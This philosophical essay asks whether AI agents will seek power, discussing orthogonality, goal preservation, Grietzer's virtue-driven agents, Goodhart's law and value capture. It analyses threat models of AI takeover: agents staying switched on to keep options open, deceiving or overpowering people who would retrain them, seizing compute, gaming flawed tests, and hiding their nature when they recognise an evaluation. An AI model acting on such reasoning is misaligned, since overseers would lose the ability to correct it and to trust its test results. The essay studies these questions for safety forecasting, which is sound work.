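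A Humean can accept nearly all of this. If the agent's other ends guide the choice, the choice still depends on its existing desires. The remaining dispute is whether one version of an end can be correct or can only suit the agent better. A Humean can also grant that people reason about their ends but deny that an AI agent must. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has little left to specify about that end.

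But the argument does affect forecasts about the agents people use. Users usually give an AI agent a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "improve our website", rather than a utility function, and the agent has to work out what would count as an improvement. A model in which the agent starts with a complete ranking of outcomes leaves out this step.

Adding the step does not always make the forecast more reassuring. In the earlier two-door example, the left door led to one end state and the right door led to three, and an agent with unknown goals went right with probability 3/4. Now suppose the agent itself does not yet know how much it will value each end state, but expects to find out before the final choice. It treats each value as an independent draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

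| Door | What the agent can expect |
|---|---|
| Left | 1/2, the average of one draw |
| Right | 3/4, the average of the best of three draws |

A maximiser in this position will certainly go right. An agent that is still working out what it wants may therefore have a stronger reason to keep its options open than one that already knows, and staying switched on is one way to do that.

Uncertainty about its goal can also give an agent a reason to accept correction, because, as Clark allows, it may learn from an override. If the agent treats its users' corrections as evidence about what "improve our website" means, it has a reason to leave them able to correct it. An agent that settles the meaning on its own has no comparable reason to accept correction, though it still has a reason to keep its options open. So a forecaster needs to know how the agent works out what its goal means.

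### Coming to value something new

Some people try to acquire ends that they do not yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to become, for example, lovers of classical music. A student who finds symphonies dull may take a class in the hope of coming to love them. Callard's argument can be put like this:

1. People can rationally work to acquire a value that they do not yet hold.
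2. Their present desires do not fully justify the work, because they cannot yet see what is good about the thing.
3. They cannot act on the new value in the ordinary way, because they do not have it yet.
4. So they act on reasons that they only partly grasp, which the instrumental model leaves out.

A Humean will say that the student already wants to become a music lover and takes the class as a means to this. That describes the student's enrolment well enough, but it is less good at describing the student's expectation of learning in the class that their original idea of loving music was inadequate.

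Aspiration matters for forecasting because it conflicts with a convergent instrumental goal, preserving one's final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually keep the goal it has. A student who aspires to love music, by contrast, accepts a change of values without being able to justify it fully by the old ones.

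The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply preserves the claim that agents keep their final goals, but makes it less useful for prediction. An agent that will never stop making paperclips and one that will stop when it finds a better goal might each produce a factory's worth of them. Knowing that each will keep its "real" goal does not help a forecaster tell them apart.

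Ends can also change for purely instrumental reasons. In another version of Hubin's example, Amelia would have to give up everything else she cares about to have a healthy relationship with her mother. She knows that trying is hopeless, but she keeps trying as long as she values the relationship for its own sake. She would achieve her other ends better if she stopped valuing it, so it is instrumentally rational for her to try to stop. Häggström imagines a more powerful agent that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites its goal to get the paperclips. In both cases, the agent's existing ends justify the change, so the standard model can predict it. Aspiration is harder to predict because the agent's existing ends justify it only in part.

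Callard writes about human beings, whose ends keep developing as they live. An AI system that stops learning after training has less opportunity to develop new ends than one that continues to learn from its work. A forecast that assumes systems of the second kind will guard their present goals could be badly wrong. Their goals would not necessarily improve, however, since people can acquire a taste for heroin through experience as well as a taste for music.

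### Acting on a value whatever the prospects

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished two ways action can be rational. An instrumentally rational agent weighs ends, means and side effects. A value-rational agent acts on a conviction about duty, honour or faith, for the act's own sake and regardless of its prospects of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that an act might honour or respect something of value without helping to bring it about.

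Suppose a witness must decide whether to tell the truth in a political trial. Telling the truth would lower the witness's utility by 10 units, and a just verdict would raise it by 100. A witness who cares only about the verdict will tell the truth if this raises the chance of a just verdict by more than 10 percentage points. A value-rational witness will tell the truth even if the verdict is already certain.

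A Humean can fit the second witness into the formula by giving the act of telling the truth its own utility. If that utility is 20, it outweighs the loss of 10 even when telling the truth has no effect on the verdict. This redescription is legitimate, and it shows that value rationality need not conflict with the mathematics of expected utility, but it does conflict with the usual assumptions about what utilities attach to. Someone who wants just verdicts has a use for money, influence and control over judges, while someone who wants not to lie in court today has little use for any of them. An agent that wanted to minimize the total number of lies would tell one lie to prevent five, but an agent that refused to lie would not.

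Weber's distinction has more direct consequences for prediction than the other philosophical critiques discussed here. It describes a kind of motivation that some people have and for which many convergent reasons are weak. If developers could give an AI agent a firm refusal to seize control, the agent might keep to it even when seizing control would serve all its other goals. The distinction shows that a forecaster should not assume that every value is a quantity for the agent to increase, though it does not show that training can produce such a refusal or that the refusal would survive very high stakes. Agents guided by virtues or by the standards of a practice raise a related possibility.

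### Attunement

Carlsmith expects misaligned planners to seek power by default, but he also thinks the picture of rationality behind many such forecasts leaves out something important. *On attunement* (2024) discusses the picture he associates with Yudkowsky, on which rationality consists of making accurate predictions and achieving one's goals. This covers more than calculation, so someone who is indecisive, clumsy with other people's feelings or always falling off a bicycle may be failing at it. But it gives little guidance on which final goals to have, beyond not basing them on a mistaken or incomplete view of the facts.

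The gap is widest for anti-realists about ethics, who do not believe in moral truths independent of what anyone cares about. On the standard anti-realist account, goals come from desires, power helps satisfy desires, and knowledge helps people gain power. Morality is then what Carlsmith calls "another brand of paperclips", one of many things a person might happen to care about.

Carlsmith thinks people use something else, which he calls attunement, when they choose how to live. He defines it roughly as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". A person becomes less concerned with themselves, and something outside them comes to seem important in a way they had missed. His example is the novelist Zadie Smith, who for years heard Joni Mitchell's singing as noise. One day she walked around the ruins of Tintern Abbey and found herself humming one of the songs, and the same music now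 moves her to tears.

The argument in the essay has roughly this form:

1. The theory of instrumental rationality assesses final goals only by whether they rest on a good understanding of the facts.
2. Some of the experiences people trust most in choosing their goals add no new facts, and are not their strongest desires either.
3. So the theory leaves out part of how people choose their goals, and perhaps part of choosing them well.

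To support the second step, Carlsmith observes that attunement often feels like realising the importance of something one already knew. Hunger, lust and pride can be more intense than these experiences, and are certainly more common. Yet many people would not decide what their lives are for by following their most intense desire.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on moral realism. He admits that experiences of attunement pull him towards realism, because they seem to reveal something valuable beyond himself. But he also suggests that attunement may consist of ordinary knowledge and desire. On an anti-realist account, which he thinks may be roughly right, some people simply trust certain experiences of caring more than others, and this is a fact about what they care about. His practical conclusion would still hold, because an anti-realist can also want a future in which people and AI systems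 are capable of attunement.

With that concession, Carlsmith's view is compatible with much of what Humeans believe. Attunement becomes one way people's ends form, and Carlsmith doubts that it shapes everyone's ends. He hopes that future agents will be attuned, but the essay gives no grounds for predicting that they will be. A forecaster would need evidence that some AI system acquires or revises its goals through attunement. A language model's ability to write movingly about a change of heart is weak evidence, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing on the subject. Carlsmith also reports a friend's worry that designers will build agents to fit their own theory, which would make attuned agents less likely.

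### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

The critique that engages most closely with AI forecasting comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI in three lines:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
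3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument that AI is an existential risk, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI relies on general intelligence, the broad ability people have, only more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, the narrower skill Bostrom has in mind. If the meaning does change, the conclusion does not follow.

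Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning throughout creates other problems. If both premises concern general intelligence, it is hard to see why it should be compatible with every goal. People can reflect on and revise their goals, so an intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do so too. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, but they pose no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

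To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and consider it a feature of general intelligence. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go or that it is better to keep a promise than to break one. Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop there, and suspect that the line is arbitrary.

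Häggström gives the best reply, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An agent that is very good at achieving goals in many environments will think about off switches, because they affect whether it wins. It can also think about promises and killing. But it needs a standard of badness to conclude that killing everyone is bad, and its own standard counts only wins. By that standard, killing everyone would be neither good nor bad if the number of wins stayed the same. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe falsehoods, so its intelligence would keep it from believing that the killing was bad by that standard.

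The Go program could also apply someone else's standard and work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström sees no reason why it would care. On this account, the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary separates considerations relevant to the agent's goal from those that aren't. The agent can think about both, but only the relevant ones change what it does.

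Two illustrations in Müller and Cannon's own paper fit this account, because in both, wider thinking changes a subordinate goal without changing the final ends. They contrast a foot soldier, who carries out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up one battle to win the war. Winning the war is still the general's final end. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both can enjoy the game. The adult has several ends, and beating the child is not the most important of them.

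Häggström argues that reflection would make every superintelligent agent moral only if three disputed claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it would compel such an agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that it would defeat most of his argument. His answer to Lindenfors assumed that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible, and the Tall Order would make it impossible.

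Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that a brilliant planner might be unable to grasp moral facts. *The domain of orthogonality* points out that this reply depends on such an agent being possible. We still have to ask which combinations of intelligence and goals that condition rules out.

The Tall Order would not guarantee human survival either. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent agent that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, although they do not endorse that view. They also grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used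 it badly. So even if their objection succeeds, it does not remove the practical reason for concern.

Müller and Cannon's evidence is more useful for judging which kinds of agent are likely than which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk slide from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. In humans, the one kind of general intelligence we know well, the ability to take a wider view comes with a habit of questioning one's goals. That is some evidence that the two might develop together in AI systems.

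Häggström argues that humans are a special case because they do not know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. They try out different goals until something fits, and others can easily influence them. A paperclip maximiser knows exactly what its goal is, so it has nothing to search for. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend on AI systems having a clear final goal and knowing what it is. Developers train language models on human writing and then on many different tasks, without writing in a final goal. This training could leave a model with several vague and conflicting aims. Such a model would resemble Häggström's humans more than his maximiser, and the argument for goal preservation would apply to it only weakly.

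Häggström credits the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with a way to describe the possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As an agent reflects on its goals, it moves through the space of possible goals and may eventually settle somewhere. Under the orthogonality thesis it could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order in only one place. If the truth is in between, reflection could end in a limited number of places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then need to start a system close enough to a good endpoint for reflection to take it there. Forecasters would need to study how reflection changes the goals a system gets from training.

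## How would an agent act that is guided by practices or virtues?

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (2026), in the online AI magazine The Gradient, is the fullest alternative to the model of the agent as a maximiser. It argues that rational people do not have goals, in the sense of final outcomes at which all their actions aim, and that rational AI systems should not have them either. For example, a witness can tell the truth regardless of the verdict without trying to bring about as much truth-telling as possible. Grietzer thinks that much of human life works like this, and that AI agents could too. If developers built such agents, forecasts based on convergent instrumental goals could be wrong about them, especially about whether they would seize resources.

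### Practices and their standards

Grietzer takes the idea of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* (1981) defines it as a complex, cooperative human activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people achieve "goods internal to that form of activity". A beautiful attack is a good internal to chess. Prize money is an external good, attached to chess only by social circumstances. A player can win the money by cheating but can't achieve the internal good that way.

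The main example in Grietzer's essay is research mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. A piece of mathematics can be good because it has an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear explanation, among other qualities, and work that has one of these may lack the others. But Tao notices that good mathematics of one kind "tends to beget more good mathematics" of other kinds. The best work builds on earlier achievements and leads to later ones.

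A mathematician might be trying to do excellent mathematics now, or to cause as much excellent mathematics as possible in the long run. Grietzer thinks Tao's account doesn't specify which aim because the choice seldom matters. The best mathematics someone could do today is usually also the work that will lead to the most good mathematics later. Grietzer's formula for this pattern is "promote x x-ingly". For example, mathematicians promote mathematics by doing mathematics, and friends deepen a friendship by acting as friends.

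The formula works only for values of x where doing x well reliably tends to bring about more x. Extravagance fails this test because someone who spends lavishly today has less to spend tomorrow. Health passes because a healthy body maintains itself, so a healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes. Passing the test isn't enough to define a quality, since healthy humans also tend to stay healthy and we can still tell them from tigers. The test also allows for exceptions. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand, in which case that very dull work would do the most for mathematics.

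Grietzer believes that virtues such as kindness and honesty roughly pass the test as well, because being kind to people can be an effective way to make them kinder. Unlike mathematics, kindness has no field of its own. He calls it an adverbial practice because people can teach, trade or argue kindly.

### A rule for choosing

Grietzer offers a first version of a decision rule for an agent that values such a quality. For kindness, the agent rates how kind each available act is, and estimates how much kindness its own later acts would show if it chose that act. Each of these becomes a score with an upper limit, and the limit on the score for later acts is lower. The agent picks the act with the highest total:

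Total = score for the act + score for expected later acts

Suppose the act can score up to 10 and later acts up to 3. The agent can do something cruel that would lead to a great deal of later kindness, or something kind that would lead to slightly less.

| Option | The act itself (up to 10) | Later acts (up to 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel act that secures much later kindness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
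| Kind and effective act | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

A maximiser of future kindness chooses the cruel act because it considers only later acts, while Grietzer's agent chooses the kind one. Grietzer's agent will still accept a slightly less kind act for a much kinder future. For example, it prefers an act that scores 6 for present kindness and 2.5 for future kindness to one that scores 7 and 0.5. But it will never give up more than 3 points of present kindness, because the future can add at most 3.

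*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier post with the same rule, explains that these scores only describe how the agent behaves, and that the agent need not represent them anywhere. Grietzer also accepts that an observer could describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, though with an odd-looking utility function. Like the truthful witness, the agent attaches utility to the act itself as well as to its consequences.

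### What the agent would do about power

Suppose an AI system could take over a data centre and use it to prove more theorems. A maximiser of mathematics would weigh the extra theorems against the risk of failure. An agent that promotes mathematics mathematically would try to influence the future only by producing good mathematics that others take up. It might gain a lot of computing power, but only because its work had impressed the people who control the computers.

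Grietzer illustrates the difference with two ways to become a great actor. One is to become President of the United States first, after which famous directors will be eager to help. The other is to start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better and better directors. The second route also builds a kind of capital, but an actor's skill and reputation are much less useful for other purposes than the presidency. On Grietzer's model, each agent gathers resources suited to its own practice, so agents converge less than the standard model predicts.

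The two models also make different predictions about how agents protect their values. An agent that wanted to maximise its transparency over its lifetime would have a reason to deceive or overpower anyone who might retrain it to be less transparent. An agent that promotes transparency by transparent means would also want to stay transparent and would try to cultivate the trait in itself, but it would not deceive or overpower people to keep it.

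These differences might make training errors less dangerous when the target is a virtue. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs*, a forum post, imagines developers who aim for an AI that maximises human flourishing and accidentally get one that maximises something subtly different, "schmuman schmourishing". The best way to maximise this might still be to take over the world first. If they aim for a loyal friend and get a "schmoyal schmend", it would have no obvious reason to take over anything. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He thinks safety depends more on an AI's motives for rejecting rogue actions than on whether it shares our long-term goals, and that this leaves more room for error.

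One reader of the forum post replied that power helps with virtues as well. An AI that wanted to be an equal partner to everyone could seize power and enforce equality. Grietzer's rule excludes this plan, because forcing people to be equal is a poor way of treating them as equals. But the rule doesn't exclude seizing power when doing so is compatible with the quality the agent values. An agent that valued only honesty could announce that it was about to take over a power station and then do so without being dishonest. Some dangerous qualities also satisfy "promote x x-ingly". Conquest is an example, since a successful conqueror gains the means for further conquests. A forecaster therefore has to know which qualities an agent values as well as how it values them.

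### Where does a practice end?

A mathematician working on a proof might pick up a pen, take a bus to the office or buy amphetamines. Grietzer asks which of these acts are part of doing mathematics. The same question arises for an AI mathematician that opens a programming tool, searches the web for new papers, or "harvests Earth for compute".

The decision rule makes this problem severe. With the scores above, an act that does not count as mathematics can total at most 3. An agent that did not count repairs as mathematics would therefore keep working on any proof worth more than 3 points until its computer broke down. If it counts acquiring equipment as mathematics, it can keep its computer running, but then it needs some other reason not to steal a thousand more computers.

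Grietzer admits that a practice's boundaries are complicated and that it may have several natural ones. But he thinks a practice is enough like an organism to distinguish its own development from outside help. He suggests pairing each practice with a support practice, which supplies resources and maintenance according to its own standards. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without becoming part of it.

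This account still leaves out people outside the practice. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that looks after one couple's marriage impeccably while stripping the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist. He answers that agents must carry on every practice and every supporting practice kindly, respectfully, honestly and peacefully. So the virtues would keep the AI mathematician from taking over other people's computers, which its devotion to mathematics alone might not do. The essay leaves open how the virtues fit together, although an agent will sometimes have to choose between, say, kindness and honesty.

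### Would a sophisticated maximiser behave the same way?

Intelligent maximisers know that ruthless plans often backfire. A maximiser that wanted more kindness in the world might decide that the best policy was to act kindly and never consider anything else. If so, Grietzer's model might only describe good strategy for a maximiser.

Grietzer replies that the total this maximiser is meant to increase often has no clear meaning. Suppose Aristotle's work is the greatest achievement in philosophy. Someone who wanted to maximise philosophical excellence would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, and whether a second Aristotle with the same ideas counts as much as the first. Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher who tries to do good philosophy never has to answer such questions, because they only need to compare the ways their own work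 might influence the subject.

That is a good objection to maximising as an ideal, but it is less useful for predicting how a machine will act, because a machine could maximise an arbitrary total just as well as a sensible one.

Grietzer agrees with much of the objection as it applies to behaviour. A government that wants to maximise democracy might set up a secret police to kill democracy's enemies, and fund it according to how many enemies it reports. The police could then grow until they distorted the government's efforts. A maximiser that foresaw this might well go back to promoting democracy democratically. But Grietzer concedes that this risk might not deter a "god-like optimizer" that could simulate the future of whole civilisations.

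Suppose a cruel plan would lead to 100 units of later kindness if it worked and none if it failed, while a kind plan would reliably lead to 40. A maximiser will choose the cruel plan if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. It acts kindly while it is a poor planner and puts the chance at 10 per cent, but switches to cruelty if it becomes a better planner and the chance rises to 60 per cent. Grietzer's agent does not switch, because the cruel act can never score more than 4 in total, while the kind act scores 7 before its effects are counted.

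So the two models predict the same behaviour from weak agents and different behaviour from strong ones. A forecaster could not tell from a weak agent's long record of kindness which model fits it. Grietzer thinks the difference favours his agent, because the "kindness" a powerful maximiser filled the future with would probably not be what we mean by the word. Requiring the agent to act kindly at every step limits the damage if its idea of future kindness is wrong.

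### Would such agents survive competition?

One reader of *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a post that recommends virtues as a target for AI training, objected that an AI committed to honesty and fair play is at a disadvantage against an AI that will do whatever it takes to win.

Grietzer argues that maximisers have weaknesses of their own. A maximiser creates subordinate processes to serve its goal, much as a government creates a secret police, and a process that gains power by appearing to serve the goal may replace it. An agent that does everything kindly can hold all its parts to the same standard of kindness. Training also tends to strengthen whatever has just succeeded, so a kind act that leads to more kindness reinforces kindness, while a cruel act that does so reinforces cruelty.

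For this to work in practice, developers need to be able to make a system more capable without making it less kind. Grietzer compares the system to an engineering manager. Perhaps the most effective managers are ruthless, but a nice manager can keep getting better at the job by learning techniques that a nice person can use. This shows that nice managers can improve, but not that they can keep up with ruthless ones, and the outcome of a contest for control depends on relative strength. The earlier post's claim is more cautious and covers only agents at or below human level.

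Grietzer supports these claims with arguments and analogies, not experiments. *Virtue-ethical rationality and training dynamics*, a funding page for an earlier stage of the work, proposed a three- to four-month project to begin testing the claims and produce guidelines for training language models.

An agent's virtues may also compete with its other motives. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, considers an agent that wants people and animals to feel more pleasure and also takes pride in following social norms. The agent might never break a norm, but it could gradually and unintentionally shift the norms until they allowed it to replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes is not sure that this would happen, but he worries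 that the agent's desire for an outcome would eventually override its pride in following norms. This is a problem for Grietzer, who wants the standards of a practice to develop through what its members do. If every small step meets the standards of its time, requiring the agent to act well at each step does not stop the drift.

Animals are the best evidence that agents can survive competition without a single overriding goal. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection has given them many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, and that nothing combines these into one utility function. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Fear makes it run when it hears a twig crack, even if it was approaching food. People ignore their diets when they are very hungry. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as a strength, because when one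 mechanism favours an extreme plan, others counteract it.

However, an agent with many goals can still seek power. Heylighen says that natural selection gave social animals an instinct for dominance, and mentions would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings. He expects AI systems to lack this instinct because people select them for being useful. That is more reassuring about a chatbot than about an agent that carries out long projects, which may be useful partly because it acquires resources and removes obstacles.

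Heylighen also argues that an agent single-mindedly pursuing one goal could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a chess player faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would be worse off. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would then have to deal with rust. Heylighen concludes that real intelligence needs many values to pick out what is relevant. No agent can examine so many possibilities, so none can maximise perfectly in a complicated world. But chess programs cannot examine every sequence either, and they beat every human player while pursuing nothing except winning. An agent with a single goal can evidently be very skilled in a narrow field,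 and Heylighen's argument does not establish where that stops being true.

### The difficulty of checking for virtue

*Aligning to Virtues* compares virtues with three other things that developers could aim for:

- **Good outcomes.** An AI system that pursues outcomes has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who want different outcomes or do not trust it.
- **Fixed rules.** Rules such as never harming humans are safer but too rigid. Something that is fine for one AI system to do might be very harmful if a million did it.
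- **Obedience.** An obedient system will help whoever controls it, including a terrorist or a dictator.

Virtues such as integrity and kindness are supposed to be more flexible than rules without giving an AI system the same reason to seek power that goals do. For example, someone can obey a rule against lying and still mislead people, but an honest person also tries to make sure that others understand. A firmly honest agent is also harder to talk into a white lie than one that weighs consequences. *Aligning to Virtues* therefore suggests that an AI system that starts out virtuous might resist later attempts to train it to do harm. But if the first round of training went slightly wrong, the same resistance could keep developers from correcting the system.

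Readers objected that words like "kindness" and "duty" are vague, and asked whom the system would be kind to and what it would have a duty to. People may agree that a politician should have integrity and still disagree about almost every case. One reader would rather have a cold calculator of consequences running the US aviation authority than an honest, fair AI that did not think hard about whether planes crash. Another replied that a superintelligent calculator told to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both caricatures are unfair, because a virtuous agent can think about consequences. Another commenter, in the discussion of virtue-driven AIs, pointed out that Aristotle's virtues include practical wisdom, which involves knowing what one's actions will lead to.

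*Aligning to Virtues* concedes that the main drawback of its proposal is that virtues leave an AI system more freedom in how it decides, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked. Developers can test a rule against lying by looking for false statements, but to test for honesty they must also judge whether true statements gave the user a false impression, and reasonable judges may disagree. The post replies that AI systems in general will become harder to check as they improve, so developers may as well plan for it. That is probably true, but a rule whose violations are easy to see still has an advantage.

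The post also describes it as an advantage that capable systems will know when they are being tested, because a virtuous agent needs to understand its real situation to act well. One reader replied that developers run such tests because they do not yet know whether the system is virtuous. The most important tests would have to offer the system a cruel plan that it believed would work, since that is where Grietzer's agent and a sophisticated maximiser would act differently. A maximiser that recognised the test would have good reason to choose the kind act as well.

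## What is lost when only measurable considerations count?

Testing for honesty is harder than testing for false statements. More generally, when people can count only one of two equally important things, they tend to train for, reward and forecast that one. In expected utility theory, an agent's utility function is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about. But somebody has to write that function down or infer it from the agent's choices, and for several reasons they may leave considerations out.

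### Four senses of "unmeasurable"

| Why nobody has a number for it | Example | Can a utility function represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it yet | How often a new AI agent deletes files it should keep | Yes, with probabilities for the possible rates |
| People can measure only a proxy | Fitness, which a wristband records as steps | Yes, but a function written in steps represents steps |
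| The options are comparable but share no common scale | A lifetime's achievement and a slice of apple pie | It can represent the ranking, but the distance may have no meaning |
| It is not a matter of quantity | Keeping a promise | Only by attaching a number to the act or to the whole history |

The example of the pie and the achievement comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017). No unit measures how much each adds to a life, yet the achievement is clearly better. Any two numbers can represent that ranking if the achievement gets the larger one. But the size of the gap between them is meaningful only if the agent can say, for example, how much risk of losing the achievement it would accept to get the pie, and it may have no answer. Values that cannot be placed on a common scale are called incommensurable. Some philosophers reserve the word for a harder case, in which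 neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward functions common in machine learning cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise. These functions add up a reward for each state and action, but whether handing over ten pounds keeps a promise depends on what somebody said last week. A utility function over whole histories can express the wish, but Shah pointed out that such functions can fit any behaviour. Fitting one to an agent that kept a promise therefore doesn't tell a forecaster why the agent kept it or whether it will keep the next one.

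### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a company wants a program that does a certain job well. For most programs, true quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and an automatic test measures it exactly. But one program in a hundred exploits a flaw in the test and scores 11, even though it does nothing useful and its true quality is 0. The company generates a number of programs and keeps the one with the highest score.

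| Programs tried | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 11.0 | 0.1 |

Trying ten programs instead of one helps a great deal. With 500, the company almost always ends up with a useless program, even though its scores are the highest yet. The test is right about 99 programs in 100 in every row, but the more programs the company tries, the more likely it is to find one that the test gets wrong.

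Some errors are less destructive. If true quality and error both followed normal distributions with the same spread, half of the winner's lead over the average program would be luck, but trying more programs would still produce a better winner on average. The worst errors can outweigh any real difference in quality. The AI system that drove its boat in circles to hit the same green blocks exploited such an error.

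A forecaster who knows what the company wants can predict the result of a light search fairly well, but predicting the result of a heavy search requires knowing the flaws in the test. Selection is enough to produce the result, even if the winning program doesn't want a high score or anything else.

### When the metric becomes the goal

The company in this example still wants a good program and would be dismayed to learn what it had bought. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people who would no longer mind. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified, often numerical version of them and lets it take over their reasoning without adapting it to their own life. In one of Nguyen's examples, a couple on a long-planned European holiday refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because their fitness trackers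 showed they had not met their daily goals. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only one of these for which they had a clear score.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied *US News and World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research or service to a local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most schools worked to improve their rank, and most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

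Nguyen thinks the administrators and the applicants may have changed for different reasons. A school that dropped in the rankings lost donations and applications, so its administrators had to pursue rank even if they still valued the old mission as much. Many applicants, however, seem to have come to care about rank itself. While the rankings exist, a forecaster can predict both groups in the same way. If the magazine stopped publishing them, the administrators would probably go back to their missions, but the applicants might look for another ranking.

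People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy and more capable might count steps for a few months, then ask whether the walking has helped, and drop the target if it has not. People who are captured also don't always notice. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, yet judge every article she writes by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture. Because it can happen, asking people about their values is a poor way to find out whether they have been captured. Nguyen has since written a book on the subject, *The Score*. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that technologies as well as institutions can supply the simplified values.

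Captured values are clear, consistent and easy to explain, which is much of their appeal. They also make people easier to predict. A law school applicant who cares only about rank is close to a maximiser with a known utility function, and is easier to predict than one who is still working out what kind of lawyer to be. A model that assumes people pursue scores may therefore become more accurate as scores spread, even if it did not describe people well before.

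### Why a small improvement may not settle a choice

Even someone who resists every metric has to choose between options that differ in kind. The example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album showed that an agent can still lack a preference after one option is slightly improved. In *Hard Choices*, Chang makes a parallel argument about how good the options are. A diner finds a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie delicious in different ways and judges that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still does not taste better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet. The two original desserts are therefore not equally good, even though neither is better, which leaves the question of how they compare.

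*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Many philosophers have concluded that such pairs are incomparable, but Chang holds that they are comparable and "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Unlike equally good options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference does not favour either of them. For example, a tart, cool pleasure is very different from a sweet, comforting one, but neither is better.

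*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Chang's argument that pairs such as Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. The argument uses a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A small difference in one respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so we can work back up the line and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Arguments of this form need care, since a similar chain, removing one hair at a time, seems to prove that nobody is bald. Chang acknowledges the resemblance, but argues that the hard cases are not just borderline cases of "better".

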